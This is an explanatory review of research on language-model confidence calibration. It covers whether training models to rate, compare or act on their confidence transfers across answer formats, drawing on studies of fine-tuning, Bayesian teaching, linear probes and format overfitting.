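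In three of these four cases, training can improve the percentages without improving the decisions, so that result alone would not show that the model lacks a common confidence. It would help to know whether the percentages and passes agree more after training, even when only wrong answers are compared. If they do, the percentages have probably become a better report of something the decisions already used, because those answers don't differ in accuracy.

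## Does training a model to state its confidence improve its other confidence judgements?

Before any confidence training, a model's numbers, labels and decisions often imply different levels of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used two tasks to test whether training one kind of confidence judgement improves another. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the comparison task, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ratings, comparisons or both, and tested each copy on both tasks.

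### Turning repeated answers into training targets

Nobody can look up the right confidence for a model's answer, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated it from the model's own behaviour:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and found the most common one. The share of the ten that match it is the consistency score. If eight answers to the planet question are "Jupiter", the score is 0.8.
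2. They took all the questions in the dataset with that score and calculated how often the most common answer was right. On a hard test such as MMLU-Pro, this might be only 35%.
3. They trained the model to write the most common answer along with that accuracy, after adding or subtracting a random amount of up to 0.05. A target could read "The answer is Jupiter and my confidence score is 0.37."

For the comparison task, the model was trained to pick the question with the higher consistency score in each pair. The training targets contain no confidence numbers.

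The rating targets include the most common answer even when it is wrong, so the training doesn't teach better answers. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by only 0.01 on average. A higher AUC after training must therefore come mostly from better ratings.

Step 2 mainly affects calibration. When the researchers skipped it and trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw consistency scores, the model's AUC on GSM8K was 0.79 instead of 0.76, but its ECE was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The raw scores put the questions in a useful order but were too high. The random amounts in step 3 hardly changed either measure, although with them the model used 81 different numbers on TriviaQA instead of 12. Using more numbers therefore doesn't necessarily make the ratings more informative.

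### What carried over between the tasks

Training GPT-4.1-mini to rate its confidence clearly improved its ratings. Its ECE on new GSM8K questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The fall would have been smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers had removed many questions that the model answered the same way every time, and it got only 21% of the rest right. Stating 21% on every question would have brought the ECE close to zero without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. A control with shuffled confidence targets can help to detect this shortcut. The rise in AUC from 0.53 to 0.76 shows that the model learned more than the shortcut.

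The researchers then tested transfer between the tasks on three benchmarks not used in training: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). Training on comparisons changed the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings by −0.02 (95% confidence interval: −0.04 to 0.01) and left their ECE unchanged. Training on ratings changed the comparison score by −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01).

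That comparison score measures how often the model picked the question with the higher consistency score. The score based on correct answers, described earlier, is more comparable to the AUC of ratings, and it changed by 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines rather than drawing on a single signal of uncertainty for both.

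Their supplementary results also cover the subjects used in training. The table below shows the change in AUC, averaged with equal weight over three benchmarks per column, and scores comparisons by correct answers. The researchers' pooled figures weight the benchmarks differently, which may explain why they report 0.00 where the table has +0.03. The matched tests are in bold.

| Model and training | Ratings, trained subjects | Comparisons, trained subjects | Ratings, new subjects | Comparisons, new subjects |
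|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, ratings | **+0.17** | −0.02 | **+0.05** | +0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons | +0.04 | **+0.03** | −0.02 | **+0.06** |
| GPT-4.1-mini, both | **+0.16** | **+0.05** | **+0.08** | **+0.09** |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ratings | **+0.15** | −0.01 | **+0.07** | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, comparisons | −0.02 | **+0.11** | 0.00 | **+0.09** |
| Llama-3.1-70B, both | **+0.17** | **+0.09** | **+0.10** | **+0.07** |

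In both models, rating training greatly improved ratings on the trained subjects but did not improve comparisons. It is less clear whether comparison training improves ratings. Comparison training on all three subjects raised GPT-4.1-mini's comparison AUC on MMLU-Pro from 0.55 to 0.65 and its rating AUC from 0.52 to 0.60, so most of the gain seems to have carried over to ratings. On the new subjects, the comparison gain did not carry over, although it was smaller than the 0.17 that rating training had added on the trained subjects.

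The Llama-3.1-70B results are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Comparison training raised the model's comparison AUC on GSM8K from 0.58 to 0.75, but its rating AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.59. If comparisons and ratings relied on the same estimate and training had improved it this much, the ratings should have improved too, unless something hid the improvement.

### Whether the tasks use separate routines

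The lack of transfer in calibration is unsurprising because comparison training doesn't teach the model which confidence levels match its accuracy. A model can learn to rank questions perfectly by difficulty and still state 95% confidence for the easiest and 85% for the hardest, even if it gets most of them wrong.

AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, not their scale. If the model used one estimate for both tasks, comparison training that improved the estimate should also improve the order of its ratings. This is why Steyvers and colleagues found the lack of an AUC gain more surprising. But before training, both models' ratings clustered around a few values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and comparison training gave the models no practice at using other numbers. The estimate could therefore have improved without improving the order of the ratings.

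Crowding can't explain why rating training failed to improve comparisons, because in a comparison the model has to pick one question or the other. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings were almost useless before training, with an AUC of 0.53, but its comparison AUC was already 0.75. Rating training on all three subjects then raised the rating AUC to 0.77. The training may have only taught the model to express in numbers a distinction it could already make when comparing questions, which would explain why its comparisons didn't improve.

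This explanation doesn't fit every result. The comparison test used only pairs with different consistency scores, which are probably easier to tell apart than random pairs. Llama-3.1-70B was also no better at comparing than at rating before training, with a comparison AUC of 0.58 and a rating AUC of 0.62 on GSM8K. Rating training greatly improved its ratings but not its comparisons, so it is harder to explain the improvement as better reporting of information the model already had.

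There is some evidence that a model can represent its stated confidence separately from its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict each from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. Both could be predicted, but from almost unrelated directions in that activity. Training a model to state its confidence could therefore strengthen the link between the two without changing how the model compares questions, though the paper did not test this.

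### Another format or another task?

In these experiments, moving from ratings to comparisons changes the task as well as the response format. After answering a question, the model rates its confidence in that answer by writing a number. In a comparison, it picks one of two questions before answering either.

Whether a model judges its confidence before or after answering could matter a great deal. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers to estimate the chance of a correct answer from models' internal activity before and after they solved a problem. The estimates were more accurate when based on the activity after solving. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes research that traced stated confidence to information stored close to the answer, which the model retrieves when someone asks how sure it is. A model that hasn't answered yet can't retrieve that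 information, so it has to judge how hard the question looks.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, used a comparison that avoids this problem. Each model was given two questions with its own answers and chose the answer it was more confident in. The researchers expected this to be easier than choosing between ratings such as 85% and 90%, and they combined many comparisons into a confidence score for each question. Testing a rating-trained model this way would keep the timing the same and change only the response type and the judgement. If the model improved on these comparisons but not on the original ones, that would suggest timing was the obstacle.

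### Training on both tasks

Training GPT-4.1-mini on both ratings and comparisons produced better ratings on the new subjects than training it on ratings alone. The jointly trained copy's rating AUC was 0.03 higher than the rating-only copy's (0.01 to 0.06), and its ECE was 0.04 lower. This difference is better evidence that something carries over between the tasks than good results on both would be, because the jointly trained copy practised both. If the tasks used completely separate routines, adding comparisons should not have improved the ratings.

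Joint training also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons. Its average consistency score on the new subjects was 0.73, compared with 0.67 after comparison training alone. Most of that difference came from LegalBench, where the score was 0.71 instead of 0.58. On the trained subjects, joint training gave almost the same results as training on each task separately.

In Llama-3.1-70B, combining the two kinds of training helped only the ratings. Adding comparisons to rating training raised the model's rating AUC on the new subjects by 0.03, as in GPT-4.1-mini. Adding ratings to comparison training lowered its comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66, though both scores were well above the starting model's 0.57. So a developer who cares only about comparisons might do better to train only on comparisons, at least with this model.

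Combining the tasks also gives a model more training examples, and more ratings might have improved the ratings as much as the comparisons did. To find out, researchers would need to compare joint training with training on the same number of examples from one task. Without that comparison, the results suggest some sharing between the tasks but don't establish it.

### New subjects and new kinds of answer

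Improvements in confidence judgements carried over better when the subject changed but the model still had to state a number. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained to rate its confidence on all three datasets, its AUC rose on every new benchmark and its ECE fell on two of them.

| New benchmark | AUC, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
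| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |

TruthfulQA is the exception for calibration, probably because its questions were much easier for the model than the training questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered about 80% of them correctly, compared with 21% to 49% on the three training subjects. Training on hard questions teaches a model to state low confidence, which is too low for easy questions. Llama-3.1-70B's ECE on TruthfulQA rose by a similar amount, from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-4.1-mini's AUC also rose, so confidence ratings can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones while their overall level becomes less accurate.

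The gains also carried over to some kinds of answers the model hadn't been trained to rate. MMLU-Pro answers are letters, and TriviaQA answers are short phrases. After training only on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.41 to 0.04, and its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.78. Training only on GSM8K, which has numerical answers, raised its AUC on MMLU-Pro from 0.52 to 0.62.

Other combinations worked less well. A copy trained only on TriviaQA still had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there dropped from 21% to 6%. Together, the tests show that a model can keep part of an improvement in its confidence ratings when it rates unfamiliar answers, as long as it gives the rating in the same way. The subject and the kind of answer changed together in every test, so we can't tell which mattered more.

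### Earlier tests that changed the question

Earlier research had mostly tested whether confidence training transfers to new types of question. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The target confidence was the model's accuracy on problems of the same type and difficulty. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

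One copy of the model learned to state its confidence as a percentage, and another learned to use five labels, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, a measure similar to expected calibration error (ECE) but with the same number of answers in every bin. The last row shows the result of giving every answer the same confidence, chosen to suit the training questions.

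| Confidence | Questions with many answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained percentages | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Trained labels | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 31.1 | 8.5 |

Both trained copies did better than the constant on questions with many answers. On multiplication and division they did worse by this measure, although the labels did better by mean squared error, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training problems and 65% on questions with many answers, where the trained model was underconfident. The same kind of mismatch probably raised the ECE on TruthfulQA.

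The labels in this experiment were the first names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". Lin and colleagues had also tried words from "lowest" to "highest", but the names worked very slightly better. GPT-3 must therefore have learned from the examples which level of confidence each name stood for. It also seemed to write a percentage only if it had appeared in training. Both observations suggest that the model learned a specific way of reporting confidence, even if it based the report on information it already had.

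The two copies' errors were strongly correlated across types of problem, but each had trained in its own format. Lin and colleagues did not ask the copy trained on percentages for labels. They noted that the content and format of the questions changed little between training and testing, and suggested trying other subjects and longer answers.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, changed the question format between training and testing. They trained six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to judge whether an answer was correct, using about 20,000 graded answers. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked if the answer was right, rather than having it write a number. They trained some copies on multiple-choice answers to MMLU benchmark questions and others on free-text answers,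 then tested each on the other format.

Training often improved confidence estimates, even when the answer format changed. Transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse. A small classifier that used the internal activity of an unchanged model did not transfer well from multiple choice to free text, but fine-tuning the model itself did. The model fine-tuned on multiple choice even outperformed a classifier trained directly on free-text answers.

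In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades. The model could learn which questions tended to get wrong answers, but not what made an answer correct. It still did about as well as the small classifier, though significantly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So confidence training teaches a model partly which questions are hard and partly how to judge the answer itself. A model that compares two questions before answering can use only what it learned about questions, which is another reason to expect incomplete transfer from ratings to comparisons.

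### Four ways of writing confidence

A newer method improves confidence however the model writes it, which seems to contradict the idea that gains stay in one format. Wang and colleagues, who had found that RL could improve Qwen3-8B's ECE without improving its AUC, traced the problem to crowded confidence ratings. The model gave fewer than 5% of its answers a confidence below 0.5 before training, even though many were wrong. RL can reward only the ratings a model actually writes, and its pressure on each one is proportional to how often the model writes it:

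change in preference for a rating ∝ probability of the rating × (its expected reward − average reward)

A rating with a probability of 1% therefore gets little encouragement even when it would be far better than the usual ones. Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL so that the model starts with a wider range of ratings. They sample 50 responses to each training question and set the target confidence of each response to:

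target = 0.5 × share of responses that are correct + 0.5 × (1 if this response is correct, 0 if not)

If 60% of the responses to a question are correct, a correct one gets a target of 0.80 and an incorrect one gets 0.30. The average target is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, which matches the success rate. The researchers then choose equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all of these responses, but the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

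Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with four ways of stating confidence. The table compares RL alone with CalibSFT followed by the same RL. All training used mathematics problems, and the other tests covered general knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Confidence format | AUC, mathematics | AUC, other tests | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.24 → 0.20 |
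| Whole number, 0 to 9 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.17 |
| Probability in steps of 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.33 → 0.19 |
| Probability in steps of 0.01 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.33 → 0.18 |

CalibSFT improved every figure, so the method doesn't depend on one way of writing confidence. But the researchers rewrote the training targets for each format and tested each model only in the format it had learned, so the results don't show whether the improvement transfers between formats. A model trained on probabilities might still give poor confidence labels.

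Wang and colleagues also report that the gains extend to two other ways of estimating confidence. With CalibSFT, the AUC on the mathematics tests rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for an estimate based on token probabilities, and from 0.85 to 0.88 for one based on repeated sampling. Both estimates rely on the confidence the model had learned to write, however:

- The token-probability estimate uses the probabilities of the digits that could come first after the decimal point in the confidence rating. It gives a finer reading of the same rating, and doesn't measure the probability of the answer.
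- The sampling estimate groups responses by their answers, takes the largest group and averages the stated confidence within it. An independent estimate would use the share of responses in that group.

In these results, the trained ratings remain useful when evaluators read or combine them differently, but that doesn't show that training the model to give them improved a separate confidence judgement.

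On the tests outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning alone (CalibSFT) reduced the average ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the ratings were ordered less well. The RL method used in the table above raised the AUC to 0.69 on its own and to 0.71 after CalibSFT.

Better confidence ratings can still support better decisions when a program, rather than the model, makes the decisions. Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold below which a program would discard the model's answer, so that at most 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On mathematics, the program could accept 31.4% of the answers after RL alone and 62.6% after CalibSFT and RL. The model only had to state its confidence. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model would itself decline to answer the questions on which such a program would discard its answers.

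## Does training on choices teach a model usable probabilities?

Researchers can also reverse the confidence experiments by training a model only on decisions and testing whether its probabilities improve too. Such an improvement would be useful because good decisions are often easier to collect than correct probabilities. For example, a shop knows what each customer bought but not how likely each purchase was.

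*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. The model has to infer these weights from the user's choices. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

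Without training, three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) matched the user's choice on only 37% to 38% of new sets of flights after five rounds, compared with 33% for guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

### A Bayesian update by hand

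Bayes' rule gives the best way to learn from the user's choices:

new probability of a type of user ∝ old probability × chance that this type would make the observed choice

Suppose only price and duration matter, each on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and there are four types of user. A flight's score is its price times the price weight plus its duration times the duration weight. The user picks the flight with the highest score, shown in bold.

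| Type of user | Weights (price, duration) | Flight 1: price 0.1, duration 0.9 | Flight 2: price 0.4, duration 0.4 | Flight 3: price 0.9, duration 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | −1, 0 | **−0.10** | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Duration only | 0, −1 | −0.90 | −0.40 | **−0.10** |
| Both equally | −1, −1 | −1.00 | **−0.80** | −1.00 |
| Mostly duration | −0.5, −1 | −0.95 | −0.60 | **−0.55** |

Each type starts with a probability of 1/4. If the user picks flight 3, "price only" and "both equally" drop to 1/4 × 0 = 0, because neither would have picked it. The other two keep 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives each a new probability of 1/2.

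To make its next recommendation, the ideal assistant averages the weights of the remaining types, which gives −0.25 for price and −1 for duration. Suppose the next flights have prices of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 and durations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. Their scores are −0.65, −0.53 and −0.85, so the assistant recommends flight 2. A "duration only" user would agree, but a "mostly duration" user would pick flight 1. So the assistant can be wrong even when it makes the best use of the evidence.

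Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian assistant does the same calculation with all 624 users and four features. It matches 58% of the user's choices after one round and 81% after five.

### Two training signals

Qiu and colleagues used SFT to train two copies of each model on conversations with all 624 users. The copies differed only in the recommendations they learned to reproduce:

- **Bayesian training** uses the Bayesian assistant's recommendations. In the example, the target in the second round is flight 2 for both remaining types of user.
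- **True-choice training** uses the flight the user actually prefers. The target is flight 2 for one type and flight 1 for the other, although the evidence so far is the same.

Neither signal contains a probability or a description of the user's preferences. The table gives percent accuracy after five rounds for untrained, true-choice-trained and Bayesian-trained models, in that order.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
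|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 / 61 / 76 | 37 / 53 / 66 | 54 / 61 / 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 / 62 / 75 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 59 / 63 / 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 / 53 / 68 | 36 / 48 / 59 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

Bayesian training did better throughout, even though many of its targets were not what the user wanted. Mistakes alone don't explain this, since Gemma reached only 45% on flights when trained on true choices with 40% replaced by random wrong ones. A more likely reason is that Bayesian training always gives the same target for the same evidence, while true-choice training can give conflicting targets for it.

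The models trained only on flights, so the gains on hotels and shopping show that they learned something more general. The shopping task used real product descriptions and users with goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. But the model still answered in the same format, picking one of three options after seeing the user's earlier choices.

### Asking the model for the user's preferences

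Qiu and colleagues changed the format by asking the models questions such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" They read the probability that each model gave to each of the five numbers, then used the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to turn these ratings into a recommendation. The ratings and the models' own choices can then both be scored by the percentage of the user's choices they match.

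| Model and training | Model's own choices | Choices computed from its ratings | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37 | 48 | 46 |
| Gemma, true choices | 61 | 64 | 76 |
| Gemma, Bayesian | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| Llama, untrained | 38 | 47 | 32 |
| Llama, true choices | 62 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama, Bayesian | 75 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen, untrained | 37 | 34 | 21 |
| Qwen, true choices | 53 | 36 | 36 |
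| Qwen, Bayesian | 68 | 36 | 35 |

Bayesian training improved Gemma's choices by 39 points and its ratings by 24, although it was never trained to give ratings. Llama gained 37 and 25 points. In both models, well over half of the gain carried over to ratings, which require a different type of response and a different judgement. Qwen's choices improved by 31 points but its ratings by only 2, so an evaluator who used only the ratings would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about the users.

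Training on ratings also helped choices. When Gemma learned to reproduce the Bayesian assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, its ratings improved by 31 points and its choices by 18. Training on both ratings and choices gave 78% for choices and 79% for ratings, close to the Bayesian assistant's 81%. But choosing also requires the model to apply the preferences to the flights, which the untrained Gemma could not do well. Its choices stayed at 38% even when the prompt contained the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the preferences.

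### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the same trained models. They scored each choice by whether it matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation rather than the user's preference. Gemma matched the recommendation 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after true-choice training, while the untrained model was close to chance.

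The two copies gave their chosen flight similar probabilities, averaging 0.74 after Bayesian training and 0.72 after true-choice training. Both tended to spread their probability more evenly over the three flights when the assistant was less certain, but this correlation was much stronger after Bayesian training (0.61) than after true-choice training (0.30). The Bayesian-trained copy's probabilities were therefore a better guide to which choices were difficult.

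The researchers used linear probes to find out what the models had learned about the user's preferences. A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Researchers fit the probe's weights on examples with known answers, without changing the model. These probes had to predict the probabilities that the Bayesian assistant gave to the five possible preference weights for each feature after four rounds.

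The researchers measured the probes' error with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Giving all five weights the same probability produces an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes did no better than this in the untrained model, but their average error was 0.25 after Bayesian training and 0.40 after true-choice training. Training only on choices, with either method, had therefore made information about preferences readable inside the model.

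### Information that the choices don't reveal

Tsvilodub and colleagues then fed the probes' estimates into the Bayesian assistant's decision rule. If the resulting choices are better than the model's own, the model contains useful information that its choices don't fully reflect.

| Model | Training | Computed choices that match the assistant | Gain over the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
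| Gemma | Bayesian | 86% | +2 |
| Gemma | True choices | 78% | +9 |
| Llama | Bayesian | 86% | +3 |
| Llama | True choices | 82% | +10 |
| Qwen | Bayesian | 80% | +7 |
| Qwen | True choices | 74% | +6 |

After true-choice training, Gemma's own choices match the assistant's 69% of the time, but choices based on beliefs that probes read from inside the model match 78% of the time. Testing only the model's own choices therefore understates what this copy learned. It also exaggerates the difference between the two training signals. The Bayesian-trained copy leads by 15 points in its own choices but by only 8 when the probes supply the beliefs. Llama shows a similar pattern, but in Qwen the information inside the model is about the same after both kinds of training.

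The Qwen results show how much the method of measurement can matter. After Bayesian training, the choices computed from its ratings matched the user's only 36% of the time, while the choices computed from probes matched the assistant's 80% of the time. These percentages use different answer keys, but chance is about a third for both. Qwen had information about the users' preferences that was almost entirely missing from its ratings.

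### Changing a belief and exchanging beliefs

A model can contain information without using it, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested for use by changing the models' internal activity. For each feature, they took the 500 training examples with the strongest evidence of a preference, such as for cheap flights, and averaged the model's activity over them. They blended this average into the model's activity in new conversations and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have, and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5 on this test.

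After Bayesian training, Gemma scored 0.77. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so the inserted preference influenced its choices. After true-choice training, it scored only 0.52 (0.54 in the detailed results), which suggests this copy made little use of the information the probes found. But the researchers chose the settings for the Bayesian-trained copy, and the true-choice copy may use its information in different parts of the network.

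They also exchanged beliefs between the two copies. Inserting the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs into the true-choice copy raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, while the reverse lowered the Bayesian-trained copy's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the copies had differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the first exchange should have raised the score to about 0.77. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training improves both the model's beliefs and how it turns them into choices. Alternatively, the copies may store preferences somewhat differently, so that activity from one works less well in the other.

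The intervention had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although Bayesian training had clearly improved Qwen's choices. The evidence that models use these beliefs therefore comes mainly from Gemma.

### A probe is another answer format

Some of the apparent knowledge could come from training the probes. The researchers fit them to the Bayesian assistant's beliefs, so a probe might learn to work out preferences from information about the flights instead of reading a belief the model had already formed. Probes did poorly on the untrained model, which had received the same conversations, so this is less likely. Control tasks also suggested that the probes were not simply learning the answers.

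Probes can also miss information, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can recover. Its result is therefore a lower bound on what the model contains. These probes were also less accurate on conversations unlike those used to train them. When some of the simulated user's choices were random, the probes' estimates were much too certain, and the error for Bayesian-trained Gemma rose to between 0.52 and 0.58. Making the estimates less certain by a fixed rule reduced the error to between 0.06 and 0.08. A probe's estimates, like the model's answers, can therefore contain the right information on the wrong scale.

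Even a reliable probe doesn't improve the recommendations users receive. Reaching 78% with Gemma requires access to its internal activations and a separate program to make the decision, so an ordinary user gets the 69%.

### Decisions can improve without better probabilities

The flight task may be unusually favourable to transfer. Each round brings new options, so a model needs a fairly general picture of the user's preferences to keep choosing well. In other tasks, a model may learn which action to take without learning the probability behind it.

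Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used RL to train Qwen3-8B on probabilities, decisions or an equal mix of both. In one task, the model read a description of the weather and had to estimate the probability of significant hail or decide whether to issue a warning. In another, it read a patient's clinical notes. The researchers knew the true probabilities because both tasks came from statistical models with known rules. Each decision came with the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed event. Acting is the better choice when the probability is above:

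cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed event)

If a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a missed hailstorm a penalty of 9, the model should issue a warning whenever the probability of hail is above 10%. Probabilities and decisions can therefore be scored in the same units. Decision loss is the extra expected penalty from the model's choice, compared with the best choice. Belief loss is the extra expected penalty from acting on the probability it stated. The table shows the change in each loss after training, as a share of the largest possible penalty, so more negative is better. Decisions and probabilities were requested in separate conversations.

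| Training | Weather, decision loss | Weather, belief loss | Clinical, decision loss | Clinical, belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.024 | **−0.125** | −0.025 | **−0.079** |
| Decisions only | **−0.184** | −0.020 | **−0.180** | −0.035 |
| Half of each | **−0.159** | **−0.136** | **−0.153** | **−0.069** |

Training on decisions greatly improved the decisions but barely improved the stated probabilities, and training on probabilities had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that decision training may have taught the model a shortcut from the evidence to the action. They did not use probes, so the model could also have formed better probabilities that it didn't state. Training on a mix of both improved both, with half as many examples of each. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were broadly similar.

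In the weather task, the gain from decision training shrank from 0.184 to 0.032 when the model first had to state a probability in the same conversation. This was partly because the starting model already made better decisions in this format, which left less room for improvement. The trained model may also have based its decision on the poor probability it had just written. Asking for a probability first, in order to understand a decision, could therefore change the decision.

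Developers can also train a model directly to act on its own probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that small models often acted against their stated probabilities and changed those probabilities when the stakes changed. The researchers asked each model for a probability without mentioning the stakes, then trained it to keep that probability and choose the action it implied. This made the models' decisions substantially more consistent with their probabilities, often even in subjects and wordings left out of training. But because the training targets were the models' own probabilities, the training did not make those probabilities more accurate.

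All the trained models in this section are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models for 16 kinds of probability judgement and decision about the same cases, then tested whether a single number per case could predict all the answers. In the most capable models, that number correctly ranked held-out answers about 80% to 95% of the time, but it was much less accurate in weaker models. If a capable model's decisions and stated probabilities already depend on the same belief, training one might improve the other more than it did in Qwen3-8B. Smolin and Wilder did not train any models, so this remains untested.

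## Why would a gain stay in the trained format?

Training on weather decisions taught Qwen3-8B to decide better but barely improved the probabilities it stated. This could have happened in several ways:

- The model learns the form of the answers before their content.
- RL mainly strengthens the habits of layout that earn a reward.
- Training changes whether, or in what style, the model reasons before it answers.
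- The model learns a skill that only one kind of output can use.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. They imply different results when the model gets a little practice in a new format.

### The form of an answer is easy to learn

In SFT, each example raises the probability of its target answer and lowers the probability of everything else. A model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For a one-word answer, an example pushes each word's score by:

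push = (1 if the word is the target, 0 if not) − the word's current probability

Suppose half of the targets are "True" and half are "False", and the model starts by giving each word a probability of 1%. An example with the target "True" pushes "True" up by 0.99 and "False" down by 0.01, and an example with the target "False" does the reverse. On average, each of the two words gets a push of +0.49, while all other words together get −0.98. Every example shifts probability from the other words to this pair. Once each word in the pair has a probability of 50%, the average push on both is zero, and the model can improve only by learning which questions go with which answer.

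In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 XXL, an older Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE. In this task, the model writes "True" or "False" to say whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each given with a worked example in the prompt. After 500 steps, it also wrote "True" or "False" more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

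To test whether the model learned the format first, the researchers shuffled the RTE labels, so that the model could learn nothing from them except to write "True" or "False". They then compared the weight changes computed from the shuffled data with those computed from the real data, using a measure that is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure was close to 1 at the start of training, which means the first updates taught the model almost nothing except the format. After 400 steps it had fallen to about 0.2.

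Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. In the first, they freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable numbers placed before the question in place of words. Because a model learns the answer format first, the researchers expected the soft prompt to learn it, though nothing guarantees that it learns only the format. With the soft prompt alone, the model already scored 91.3% on RTE. In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. They then remove the soft prompt for any task with a different answer format. The scores below use a different measure for each task, and higher is better.

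| Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| News summaries | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

ProMoT kept the gain on RTE and avoided most of the losses on other tasks. The order of the stages matters, because training the soft prompt and the model together left trivia accuracy below 1%.

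The best sign that a skill can carry over came from a model trained to translate English into French. With four worked examples in the prompt, its English-to-German score rose from 8.8 to 15.6 with ProMoT but fell to 0.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on one language pair can therefore improve another if the model doesn't also learn to give every answer in the trained form. But the two methods may have taught different things, so this doesn't prove that the ordinary model had the same skill and didn't show it in its answers.

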